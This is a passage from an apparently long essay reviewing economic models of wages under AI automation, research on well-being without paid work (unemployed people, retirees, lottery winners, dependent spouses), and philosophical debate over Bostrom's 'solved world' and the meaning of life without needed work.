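Restrepo thinks the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is the supply of computing, wages change gradually. If the limit is knowing how to automate the work, people with a scarce skill can earn a growing premium until machines can do all their tasks, and then their pay drops suddenly. Freelancers may have more reason to expect a sudden drop, since Claude's success rate on freelance projects more than doubled from one version to the next.

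It is unclear how soon labour's share could become tiny. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could manage about 10²¹, so eight billion brains together have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job. In the very long run, computing power could approach a limit of perhaps 10⁵⁴ operations a second, of which human brains would supply a negligible share.

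### Work that people want from people

Restrepo's most doubtful assumption is that enough computing can replace any human work. He asks whether people would really insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless machine that knew them perfectly and matched the best therapists, and whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, extra computing can make up for a missing human touch.

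He is surely right about the child, because the parents want a cure, and he may be right about many therapy patients too. But when a person's involvement is part of what is being provided, more computing can't replace it. No amount of computing could turn a recorded speech into a toast from the bride's sister, for example. For work like that, α is infinite and the limit on wages doesn't apply.

It is unclear how much people will pay for things made by a person. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), C. Blaine Horton and colleagues found that people valued pictures less when they were labelled as made by AI rather than by a person, even when they couldn't tell AI-made pictures from human-made ones. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that shoppers were keener to buy handmade products than machine-made ones as gifts for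 people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. They seemed to feel that a handmade gift contained love.

An experiment with real money was less encouraging. Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, and a colleague had ChatGPT write a short story. They told half of their readers that an AI had written it and the other half that a human had. Everybody read the first part and could then give up some of their payment and time to read the ending. Readers who thought the author was an AI judged the story more harshly, but they gave up just as much to finish it. Afterwards, nearly 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI's story.

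People may therefore overstate how much they would pay for human work, at least when they mainly want to know how a story ends. Elsewhere, too, they value human performers more in some settings than in others. They buy concert tickets although they can hear recordings for almost nothing. But when films gained recorded sound in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians and audiences kept coming, because they wanted music with the film and cared much less whether the musicians were there.

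Even a small demand for human work could support high wages if spending on it grew with income. Autor and Thompson put labour's present share of income in industrialised economies at roughly 60%. Suppose total income is now 100, so workers get 60, and machines then raise the total to 10,000. If people spend 5% of that on things that only people can provide, workers get 500, more than eight times as much as before. But if each person wants one concert a month however rich they become, and the price stays the same, spending on concerts does not grow while the rest of the economy grows 100-fold.

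Restrepo's prediction of a vanishing labour share depends partly on how much people will value human company, which nobody knows. If they kept spending a fixed share of their income on it, human company would be, in his terms, a bottleneck that computing could never remove. Rich people today spend a lot on nannies, chefs and personal trainers, but this is weak evidence that they prefer humans, because no machine yet does those jobs as well.

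The number of people it would employ is also uncertain. Fewer than one in fifty American workers has a job in arts, entertainment or recreation. About one in ten works in leisure and hospitality, but many of them cook and clean out of sight, where guests may not care who does the work. Audiences also tend to favor a few stars, so 5% of an enormous income could make some performers very rich and leave the rest with little. If the owners of computers receive most of the income, a few customers will decide who gets hired.

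Buyers must also be able to tell that a person did the work. They may assume it, as readers did with the AI-written personal messages. If human work sells for more, sellers of machine-made goods will have a reason to lie about their origin. A live performance is harder to fake than a novel, which may favour work that people do in front of the customer.

### The claim that superintelligence would be useless

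Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that very powerful AI agents might bring no economic benefit to weaker agents, including people. This contradicts Ricardo, who argued that both sides gain from trade. The contradiction comes from how their model represents trade.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates between agents. Each agent decides what share of its money to spend on its own products and with each of the others, and never changes those shares. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends elsewhere comes back only if others buy from it. Each agent cares about its average satisfaction per round in the long run.

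With two agents, suppose A gets a units of satisfaction from each dollar it spends on itself and b units from each dollar it spends with B. A spends a share p of its money with B, and B spends a share q of its money with A. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, and its satisfaction per round is

V = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

Let a = 1 and suppose B spends everything with A, so q = 1. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and V = 1. If A spends everything with B, it holds only half the money at a time, so V = b/2. A therefore gains from buying B's products only if they are more than twice as good as its own. In the model, the two agents trade only if the same condition holds for B.

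In their main result, Cai and colleagues consider two powerful AI agents and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs therefore never buy from people. Any money a person spends with an AI never comes back to people, so in the long run that person has nothing left. People do best by trading only with each other, and they gain nothing from the AIs.

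But the model has no separate goods and no prices that can change. Ana could sell floor plans because the AI's owner had a better use for the AI's time, and because she could charge less than it would cost the owner to make them. In the model, a dollar spent with Ana always buys less than a dollar spent with the AI, whatever she makes, and she can't cut her price. These assumptions rule out trade based on comparative advantage from the start. They also rule out goods that some buyers would value more from a person than from any machine.

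Another odd result is that the model gives no value to a single purchase, because it averages over infinitely many rounds. If a woman spends her savings on a machine's cure for her cancer and then lives for 40 years by trading with her neighbours, the model gives the cure no value. Cai and colleagues plan to add separate goods, a growing money supply and satisfaction that counts for more when it comes sooner, and those changes could easily reverse the conclusion.

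The model describes a real problem. People can't keep buying from the owners of machines unless money comes back to the buyers. Most people now get that money through wages, but the model leaves out other routes, such as taxes, gifts and dividends. A person who owned part of the AI company would get some of their own spending back.

The other two groups of economists make similar proposals. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income from the gains or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. Autor and Thompson prefer to give everyone shares in productive assets from birth. They argue that regular payments need continuing political support, which people may find harder to win once nobody needs their work, whereas shares would make them part-owners of the machines that replaced them. Under any of these schemes, people could afford what machines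 produce even if they had nothing to sell.

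## People who already live without needing a job

Many people doubt that an income without work would be enough for a good life. In a recent American poll, 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Plenty of people already live without a job, or could if they wanted to. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on five such groups: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of the Gulf states, and people who live on a spouse's income.

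They conclude that people can live well without ordinary paid work but often don't, and that three factors explain much of the difference. People do better if they chose not to work, if they have other sources of the things a job provides besides money, and if their society accepts and supports people without jobs.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Daily feeling is how happy, sad or stressed people are from hour to hour. Life satisfaction is how they judge their life as a whole, and sense of purpose is whether they find it meaningful. A new parent who has been up all night may feel dreadful, be fairly satisfied with life and have a stronger sense of purpose than ever.

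### Unemployed people

People who want a job and can't find one are less satisfied with life and have worse mental health than people in work. This could be partly because unhappy people are more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers avoid this problem by studying factories and offices that close, since everyone there loses their job, however they were feeling. According to Chan and colleagues, workers in Denmark who lost their jobs in closures had a 79% higher risk of death that year and still had an 11% higher risk 20 years later. Denmark has generous benefits, so poverty alone probably doesn't explain this.

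Money still matters a great deal. When workplaces closed, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work. Americans with savings coped better than those without, but savings made no such difference in Europe.

In 1981 the psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that most of the distress of unemployment comes from losing five things that a job provides as a by-product: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Another psychologist, David Fryer, thought that lack of money caused most of it, because people who can't pay their bills can't plan their lives. A survey of unemployed Australians supported both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people were doing, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. Contact with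 other people didn't, perhaps because unemployed people often see as much of their friends and family as anyone else does. A guaranteed income would therefore address the largest problem, financial strain, but not the loss of status, structure and shared purpose.

Unemployment does less harm to daily feeling. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person divided the previous day into episodes and described what they had done, for how long and how they had felt. The researchers then averaged the feelings over the day, giving longer episodes more weight:

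daily feeling = h₁F₁ + h₂F₂ + h₃F₃ + …

where h is the share of waking time that an episode took up, and F is the strength of the person's positive feelings during it minus the strength of the negative ones.

The unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than the employees, and they felt worse when doing similar things. Yet the two groups felt about equally good over the whole day, because work was among the least enjoyable things the employees did. Suppose an employee spends eight hours at work with a score of 3 and eight hours on other things with a score of 5, which averages 4. An unemployed person who spends all 16 hours on other things with a score of 4 has an equally good day. On a Sunday, when neither works, the employee scores 5 and the unemployed person still scores 4. Knabe and colleagues found that the employees did feel better than the unemployed people on Sundays,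 but the difference almost disappeared on working days.

Only about 15% of the unemployed people they approached agreed to take part, and those who did may have been happier than the rest. But British data also suggest that unemployed people benefit from not spending time at work. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) report that work is one of the least enjoyable parts of an employee's day and that unemployed people spend more time on things they enjoy. They found no clear sign that unemployed people feel worse than employed people during the same activities, although an earlier version of the paper had reported that they did.

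Satisfaction and daily feeling probably differ because people judge their lives against a standard. They compare themselves with others, with their own past and with what they think a life should contain, which for most of them includes a job. Knabe and colleagues suggest that people keep this standard after losing their job, while their daily routines adapt. A question about their whole life reminds people of their place in society, which they aren't thinking about while cooking lunch. What happened to the Danish workers suggests that the low satisfaction is more than an answer to a survey question.

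### Retirees

Retirees have no job either, and they usually have less money and worse health than when they were working. Even so, more than 90% are satisfied with their lives, according to several large American surveys. In one study that followed people into retirement, about 70% changed little, about 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5%, often people who had left stressful or unhappy situations, steadily improved. The researcher found no group that stayed worse off. However, the study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some who fared worst.

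Choosing to retire seems to matter a lot for well-being. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel that they had to stop working, for example because they were ill or lost their job. They have worse physical and mental well-being than people who retired willingly, even when researchers allow for differences in health and income.

Retirement can also harm people in ways that satisfaction scores may not show. Economists comparing countries with different pension rules have found that retiring early causes a marked decline in mental abilities. People's sense of purpose also falls slightly on average, though it often rises for those who leave physically hard jobs in which they had little control.

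In Germany, people who went straight from unemployment to retirement became noticeably more satisfied with their lives, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Elsewhere in Europe, depression among such people fell by 23% when they passed the age at which they could retire early. No employer needed their work before or after, so being needed can't explain the improvement. They may have been relieved to stop worrying about finding a job. But it seems likely that much of the harm of unemployment comes from not working when other people expect it, and that the harm eases once nobody does.

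Other research on social norms supports this. Unemployment does more harm in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. In Britain, it harms people less if their partner is also unemployed, or if many people of the same sex in their region are, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find a new job. The shame might therefore fade if AI took nearly everyone's job, but if it took only some people's jobs, they would probably feel much as unemployed people do now.

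Retirees can also get some of what a job provides from volunteering. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier, more satisfied and have a stronger sense of purpose. These benefits appear with just one hour of volunteering a week and grow little beyond two. Some of this may be because healthy, cheerful people are more likely to volunteer. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated, which suggests that being useful matters to them.

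But people can also be needed too much. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who are a grandchild's main carer are often under strain.

### Lottery winners

Most people who win a lottery keep working. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85% and 89% did so. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if they had a rewarding job. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to cut their hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time.

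The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which few people could live on for the rest of their lives, so the study doesn't quite show that people want to work when they don't need the money. The American evidence is stronger. In one study the average prize was $7.2 million, and even those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, though a few huge jackpots may have raised these averages a lot.

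Lotteries are also a good way to find out what money does for people, because chance decides who gets it. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared people who had the same chances but won different amounts. Each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, and the effect didn't fade with time. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, $1 million would raise satisfaction by about 0.37 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. According to SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the mental health questions covered anxiety, sleep, and whether people felt important and able to solve everyday problems.

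Winning money, like losing a job, changes how people rate their lives more than how they feel. Winners became more satisfied with their lives mainly because they were happier with their finances. But most winners keep working, so these results show the effects of having more money and provide little evidence of how people would live without a job.

### Gulf citizens and dependent spouses

For decades the Gulf states shared their oil wealth with their citizens largely by employing them. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these countries, and about 90% in the United Arab Emirates. The jobs were secure and well paid, with light workloads. Across Arab countries, public employees report higher happiness and life satisfaction than private employees do. Many young people in the Gulf have preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up.

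This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to guarantee jobs after machines take over most work. People can apparently be content in a job that exists partly to give them an income. But both groups have jobs, so comparing them can't show how either would feel without one. The public employees may simply have liked the pay and the short days.

There is better evidence that such jobs can do lasting good. In the 1930s the US government employed young men to do conservation work through the Civilian Conservation Corps. Taking part added about a year to their lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. A randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern programme, showed similar results. But both programmes prepared young people for a world in which employers still wanted them, which may explain much of the benefit.

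Choice also matters for people who live on a spouse's income. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

People who depend on someone else's income run a risk even if they are happy with the arrangement, because the other person can end it. Women with their own income are more likely than other women to leave an unhappy marriage, but not a happy one. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, partly because many women gave up years of paid work to raise children. Dependence can be uncomfortable even while the marriage lasts. Husbands who rely entirely on their wives' earnings are more distressed than those who earn about half of the household's income. People who lived on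 payments from a government or an AI company might also be content, but they would run a similar risk because the payments could stop.

### What workers say they would do

Researchers can also ask people with jobs whether they would give them up. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. (Jacobs and the review's four authors all work at Google DeepMind, which also supported the survey.) Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers into four groups by what they rated most important about work. In a separate question, Jacobs asked them what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income instead, and they could choose several answers.

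| Main motivation | Share of workers | Would not leave for 120% of salary | Would volunteer or care for someone | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning and contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

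These shares hardly vary with income, so lower-paid workers care about more than money too. They do vary between countries. Pay came first for 38% of the American workers but only 19% of the Danes, who have much more generous public benefits.

However, the categories exaggerate the differences between people. About a third of the workers gave their top rating to two or three motivations, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those was least common. Many workers classed as seeking purpose therefore cared just as much about pay. Of those who worked mainly for pay, 79% said they would spend time on leisure, but nearly half would also volunteer or look after someone.

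To find out how much people value their jobs, Jacobs asked whether they would leave in return for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, then 70%, and so on up to 120%. A slight majority would leave for 80% or less, and about three-quarters for 100%. But a fifth of the 7,106 workers who answered would not leave even for 120%.

In Jacobs's model, the lowest income for which somebody would leave is

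T = M + (J − L)/α

where M is their salary, J is what they get from the job besides money, L is what they would get from life without it, and α converts these into money. Someone on $60,000 who would leave for $48,000 thinks that, apart from the pay, life without the job would be worth $12,000 a year more to them than the job is. Someone who turns down $72,000 values the job by more than $12,000 a year over life without it. In effect, a fifth of workers said they would give up at least a fifth of their salary in order to keep working.

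Most people therefore value something about their job besides the pay, but most would still rather be free of it. Leaving a job does not always mean giving up work. Workers who cared most about status would leave for the least money, but more than half of them would then look for other paid work or start a business.

These are survey answers, and Jacobs points out that nobody actually left a job and that people may exaggerate their attachment to work when they don't have to act on their answer. They could also exaggerate how glad they would be to leave, but the lottery studies don't clearly show this, because winners faced a different choice. A winner who stays at work gets both the prize and the wages, whereas Jacobs's workers could have the guaranteed income only if they left. That could help explain why about three-quarters of workers say they would leave for their full salary but fewer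 than one in six winners did. The overall refusal rate of one-fifth also depends partly on which countries were surveyed. In India, where most respondents were educated people with office jobs, 29% refused, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries.

### Which tasks people want to keep

Machines may also change what people do at work without taking their jobs. In an earlier survey, 202 American workers rated 171 tasks they knew well from their own jobs. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings to measure how pointless each task felt, an idea drawn from anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". Some tasks can feel more meaningful than others within the same job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' details and vital signs less meaningful.

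The more pointless a task felt, the more people wanted AI to do it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness went with an increase of 0.39 points, on a five-point scale, in how much they wanted to hand the task over. They also thought that AI would need less help from them with such tasks. (A task can feel pointless and still be useful. Another doctor may depend on those vital signs.)

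AI may not take the tasks that people would like it to. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) appear to have used the same workers and tasks. They had a language model extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI is most likely to do or speed up. Those tasks scored higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do them. Tasks that AI is less likely to affect involved more in-person meetings, relationship building and attention to feelings. The language model's ratings also linked AI to creative tasks, but the workers' own ratings didn't confirm this.

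The differences were fairly small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. If they are right, an art director might lose the enjoyable first sketch of a layout and keep the meetings with clients. Some people would prefer that, but others would lose to the machine the part of the job that gave them a sense of achievement. Employers usually decide which tasks to automate, and they have more reason to consider costs than what their staff enjoy.

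### Do people need to be needed?

The people who moved from unemployment to retirement felt better even though still nobody needed their work. This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with life without being needed by an employer, but much weaker evidence that they can be satisfied without being needed by anyone, because almost everyone in these studies was still needed by someone.

Volunteers at a food bank know that fewer people would eat if they all stayed at home. Parents without paid jobs have children who depend on them, and most lottery winners still have colleagues who depend on them. In what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, where almost no human effort is needed, a machine could run the food bank better. The volunteers might still enjoy the company and the routine, but they could no longer think they were helping anyone who would otherwise go without. No study has separated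 the benefits of company and routine from the benefit of being needed, and doing so would be hard while people's help still makes a difference.

Some of the need for people would remain even if machines did the work better. A machine might look after a toddler more safely than a grandmother, but if the child wants her in particular, a better babysitter doesn't replace her, because being with her is part of what the child wants.

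All five groups also live among people who work, and they might be more or less happy if nobody did. Unemployed people suffer partly because others have jobs, so they might suffer less in a world without jobs. Retirees may be content partly because they feel they have earned their rest. Many societies treat retirement as a reward for decades of work, and a 25-year-old who had never had a job couldn't see their free time that way. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, where the work ethic of the industrial era still shapes what people expect of each other. They didn't review trials of basic income, or poorer societies in which many people have long lived without regular jobs.

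Hobbies are perhaps the best sign that people don't need others to rely on them in everything they do. Hardly anyone needs an amateur's watercolours, yet older people with hobbies tend to have better mental health, and hobbies may also protect them against physical and mental decline. However, most people who paint at the weekend also have somebody who relies on them during the week, so it is unclear how much they would enjoy painting if it were all they had.

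## A world in which no human effort is needed

No study can show how people would live if nobody relied on them for anything, because nobody has lived that way. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines such a life. He assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. In this "solved world", as he calls it, technology has advanced about as far as it can, and machines do almost everything better than people, so human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. People can also alter their own bodies, moods and desires.

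In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom says he isn't trying to persuade anyone to want this world. He sets aside how people would reach it, including how they would make AI do what they want, stop each other from misusing it and treat digital minds fairly. Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), which has the same title as his book, quotes Bostrom comparing the thought experiment to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to show what things are made of. If you take away every practical reason for doing something, you can see whether any other reason is left.

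### From shallow to deep redundancy

In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over paid work, but people still have things to do for themselves and each other. Bostrom considers this the easier problem. He proposes a culture that values enjoyment and appreciation above usefulness. According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, this would mean replacing the whole school curriculum. People might still want more than they have. For example, two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, however rich they become. But they couldn't get a longer one by working, because nobody would pay for their work.

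Much of what people do in their free time is also useful, though. Someone without a job might run to stay healthy and study Italian to talk to her in-laws. In deep redundancy, machines make these efforts unnecessary too. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that keep people fit while they sleep, and AI that edits their brains to add knowledge and skills without study.

Editing brains would be far harder than replacing exercise. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that a machine would have to read millions to trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they already encode. It would then have to change them without damaging other knowledge or altering the person too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, so until then people will have to keep learning by reading, talking and thinking.

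A runner may want to protect her heart, but she may also like the woods at dawn, a friend's company and the chance to beat last year's time. The overnight treatment removes only the first of these reasons, but that could be enough to stop her. Many people enjoy a run once they are out, but on a wet morning they leave the house only because they think they should. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that many activities people think they value for their own sake lose their appeal when they no longer help with anything. He compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape.

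### Should a loving parent step aside?

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to raising children. Cuthbertson quotes him as writing that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The argument seems to be:

1. Loving parents want what is best for their child.
2. A machine does every part of the job better. It teaches reading better, for example, and never loses its temper.
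3. Whenever a parent does part of the job, the child therefore gets something slightly worse.
4. Loving parents should therefore leave all of it to the machine.

People already disagree about a milder version. Rodriguez and Wiblin discuss whether parents should play with their child themselves or hire a "supernanny" whose games the child would enjoy more and learn more from. When Wiblin asked people, about half thought hiring her was good parenting and half thought it was bad.

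One problem with the second step is that it considers only tasks, while a child may also benefit from a relationship that grows out of those tasks. A father who reads a bedtime story badly still gives his daughter an evening with him. If a machine reads every story, she hears better readings but may hardly know her father. Bostrom partly agrees, and told Bi that continuing an existing relationship has some value, which would be lost if a robot replaced the parent, even if it looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the swap.

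However, a newborn has hardly any existing relationship to continue. If a machine looked after her from the first hour, she would presumably come to love it, and bringing her parents back later would disrupt that bond. Anyone who thinks her parents should raise her from the start would have to show that their love gives her something the machine's care can't. That is plausible if the machine feels nothing, but harder to argue if it is conscious and cares about her.

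The argument also assumes that parents must always do what is best for their child, which hardly anyone believes. Parents move house for a job, or have a second baby when the first might do better with their full attention. Almost nobody thinks parents should give up a newborn because the couple next door is more patient. As long as the child does well, the parents' own wish to raise her is also a reason for them to do so.

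So the argument supports handing over only some parts of childcare. Parents should let the machine watch a toddler near deep water, and it would be selfish to refuse. An exhausted mother who is about to shout could let it take over for an hour. But parents can still tell bedtime stories themselves, because a slightly worse story does a child little harm. Bostrom himself makes an exception for a drawing that a child makes for their parents, who don't want a better one from a machine.

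### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence" against a futile life. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. The second is the content of experience, such as appreciating beauty or understanding a truth, which enhanced minds could do far better than ours. The third is activity that people value for its own sake.

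The fourth is artificial purpose. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole and could carry it there, but she has adopted the goal of getting it there with a club. People in a solved world could similarly choose goals that rule out having a machine do the work.

The fifth ring consists of purposes that come from other people and from traditions. If Anna wants Ben to have the birthday he hopes for, and Ben hopes that Anna herself will sing, she can't hand the task to a better singer. Some traditions also require people to take part, because a community that built robots to perform its rituals wouldn't be continuing the tradition. Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down.

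Other values would shrink, because people could no longer take pride in earning their family's living or in making the world better, at least not by doing what machines could do. Hammerton explains that this is a problem on Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds this view plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories.

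People could also remove boredom without making their lives interesting. Bostrom cites Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is very boring, even though he never feels bored. Bostrom replies that not every good thing has to be new. A person might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but their 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier.

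Hammerton's most important criticism is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh these values against each other. Such weighing is needed to judge whether a life has become better when it gains a great deal of pleasure and beauty but loses most of its purpose. Some comparisons are easy even without a theory. Hardly anyone would keep childhood leukaemia so that doctors could have the satisfaction of treating it. It is much harder to say whether a healthy person should exchange a useful life for a more enjoyable one, and the book doesn't settle this.

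In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander arranges Bostrom's answers to what people could do in such a world by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone who thinks artificial bliss is cheating can study great art. Someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest, even if a machine could carry them up, since climbers already don't count going by helicopter. Someone who insists on making a difference is harder to satisfy. Another person could pledge to be sad unless they climb Everest, so that the climb makes a difference to someone, but Alexander finds this gimmicky.

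It does seem so, perhaps because the sadness exists only to give the climber something to do. In a solved world, the sad person could have the feeling removed. A grandfather who misses his grandson could do the same, but the visit would still have a point because he wants to see the boy. The fifth ring therefore works best when people really want things from each other, and worst when they invent wants as a favour.

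Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift a year from now, a weightlifting contest would hold few surprises. Perhaps the most promising idea, which he says Bostrom mentions only in passing, is to set aside places where no machine will rescue you, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would die. Somebody would have to decide what happens if she changes her mind while falling, and whether she may give up in advance the right to call for help.

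The economist Robin Hanson complains instead, in the Overcoming Bias post *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, that Bostrom's book asks what would satisfy people much like Bostrom, academics in rich Western countries. It says little about honour or having countless descendants, which many other people have wanted. Cultures will change, so people born into a solved world may not miss what we would, but that doesn't help anyone who has to live through the change.

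### Why Lederman grieves

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, asks whether the end of human work would be a loss. He has had fits of dread about once a week since ChatGPT appeared. He begins with discovery, which his parents taught him to admire. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. Only one expedition could be first, and machines may soon get to every new idea before people do.

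Lederman concludes that being first isn't what matters. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life was any worse, because he still saved all those people. This seems right, but the aliens kept penicillin to themselves. A superintelligence would share its discoveries, so a later Fleming would have nobody left to save. The example therefore doesn't show that people can do without being useful.

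Lederman thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is clearly good in itself, and that everyone should agree that its end would be some loss. He disagrees with pessimists who think nothing could make up for that loss. Most work is worse than they admit. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, became famous for a post defending his decision to stop looking for a job and "lie flat", and many overworked young people in China agreed with him. Lederman also thinks it would be narcissistic to lament the end of other people's suffering because you lost the chance to be a hero.

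Lederman names the young Karl Marx as one of the pessimists, since Marx wrote in 1844 that people fulfil their nature by producing what others need. The philosopher Brian Leiter replies in Leiter Reports' *On dreading the AI future* (2025) that Marx's lasting ideal was work people do because they want to, so the end of necessary work would be fine. He thinks the real problem is who will control the machines. Lederman then quotes a passage in which Marx describes the enjoyment of having satisfied a human need. Leiter accepts that Marx held this view for a time, but finds it less plausible than the ideal of freely chosen work. Today, work people want to do is often also work that others need. A carpenter who loves making chairs for people who need them has both, but in a solved world she could still enjoy making chairs, though nobody would need her to make them.

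Lederman compares the loss of needed work to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. The dialects have words for every stage of preparing chestnuts, which people once depended on for food. Every hundred-yard stretch of the path up to the summer pastures has its own name, but young people now drive up too fast to use the names. The loss of the dialects is worth grieving, yet even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. In the same way, he thinks, people could reasonably grieve for needed work while believing that the world was better without it.

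His deepest fear is that he will no longer feel part of humanity's shared projects, such as the growth of knowledge. He works in "a little backwater of human thought" and can't follow everything the leading figures do, but he understands enough to feel that the effort is partly his. He expects the work of superintelligent machines to be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach.

Better explanations could help people understand what superintelligent systems do, because people can ask questions. Mathematicians can already follow an outline of the machine-written Riemann proof, though nobody could read the original. But some ideas may be beyond human understanding however well they are explained. Bostrom's assumptions allow people to enhance their minds until they understand, though someone who changed that much might no longer care about the same things. It is also unclear whether understanding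 an achievement would be enough to make people feel part of it. Football supporters say "we won" without having played, but they can imagine themselves on the pitch, which may be part of why the players' success feels like theirs.

Lederman still concludes that a solved world could be much better than ours, with more time for love and friendship, wonderful new art, and journeys to a mountain on Mars more than twice as tall as Everest. Some understanding would be worth having even if a machine reached it first. None of this consoles him much, because he trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it. He suspects that he and Lee Sedol, the Go champion, are out-of-date models whose values a later culture will rightly revise. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, also focuses on the transition to such a world and questions the common reply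 that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere. Even if most people can, a 55-year-old who has spent decades becoming good at one thing may not be able to.

### Games as a way of life

Bernard Suits proposed in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper* that the ideal life would consist of playing games. He defined playing a game broadly, as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players pursue a goal under rules that forbid the most efficient means, and accept those rules only because the rules make the activity possible. A high jumper, for example, wants to get to the other side of the bar and could walk round it, but she accepts the rule against this because otherwise there would be no high jump.

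In Bernard Suits's utopia, machines read people's minds and supply whatever they want, so nobody has to overcome any obstacle to get it. Somebody who builds a house by hand there is playing a game, even if he does exactly what a builder does today. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), John Danaher calls such cases "games by default", as opposed to "games by design" such as golf.

Danaher takes up Suits's idea as an answer to unemployment. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) says that a basic income might replace lost wages but wouldn't replace lost purpose, and offers a life of play as a reason not to despair. Elsewhere he argues that "work is bad for most people most of the time". In an essay on the website of IEET, a think tank, he draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks achieving something difficult is good in itself even if the goal is trivial. On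 this view, a climber who plans every stage of a hard route and reaches the top has done something worthwhile, even though nobody needed her to get there.

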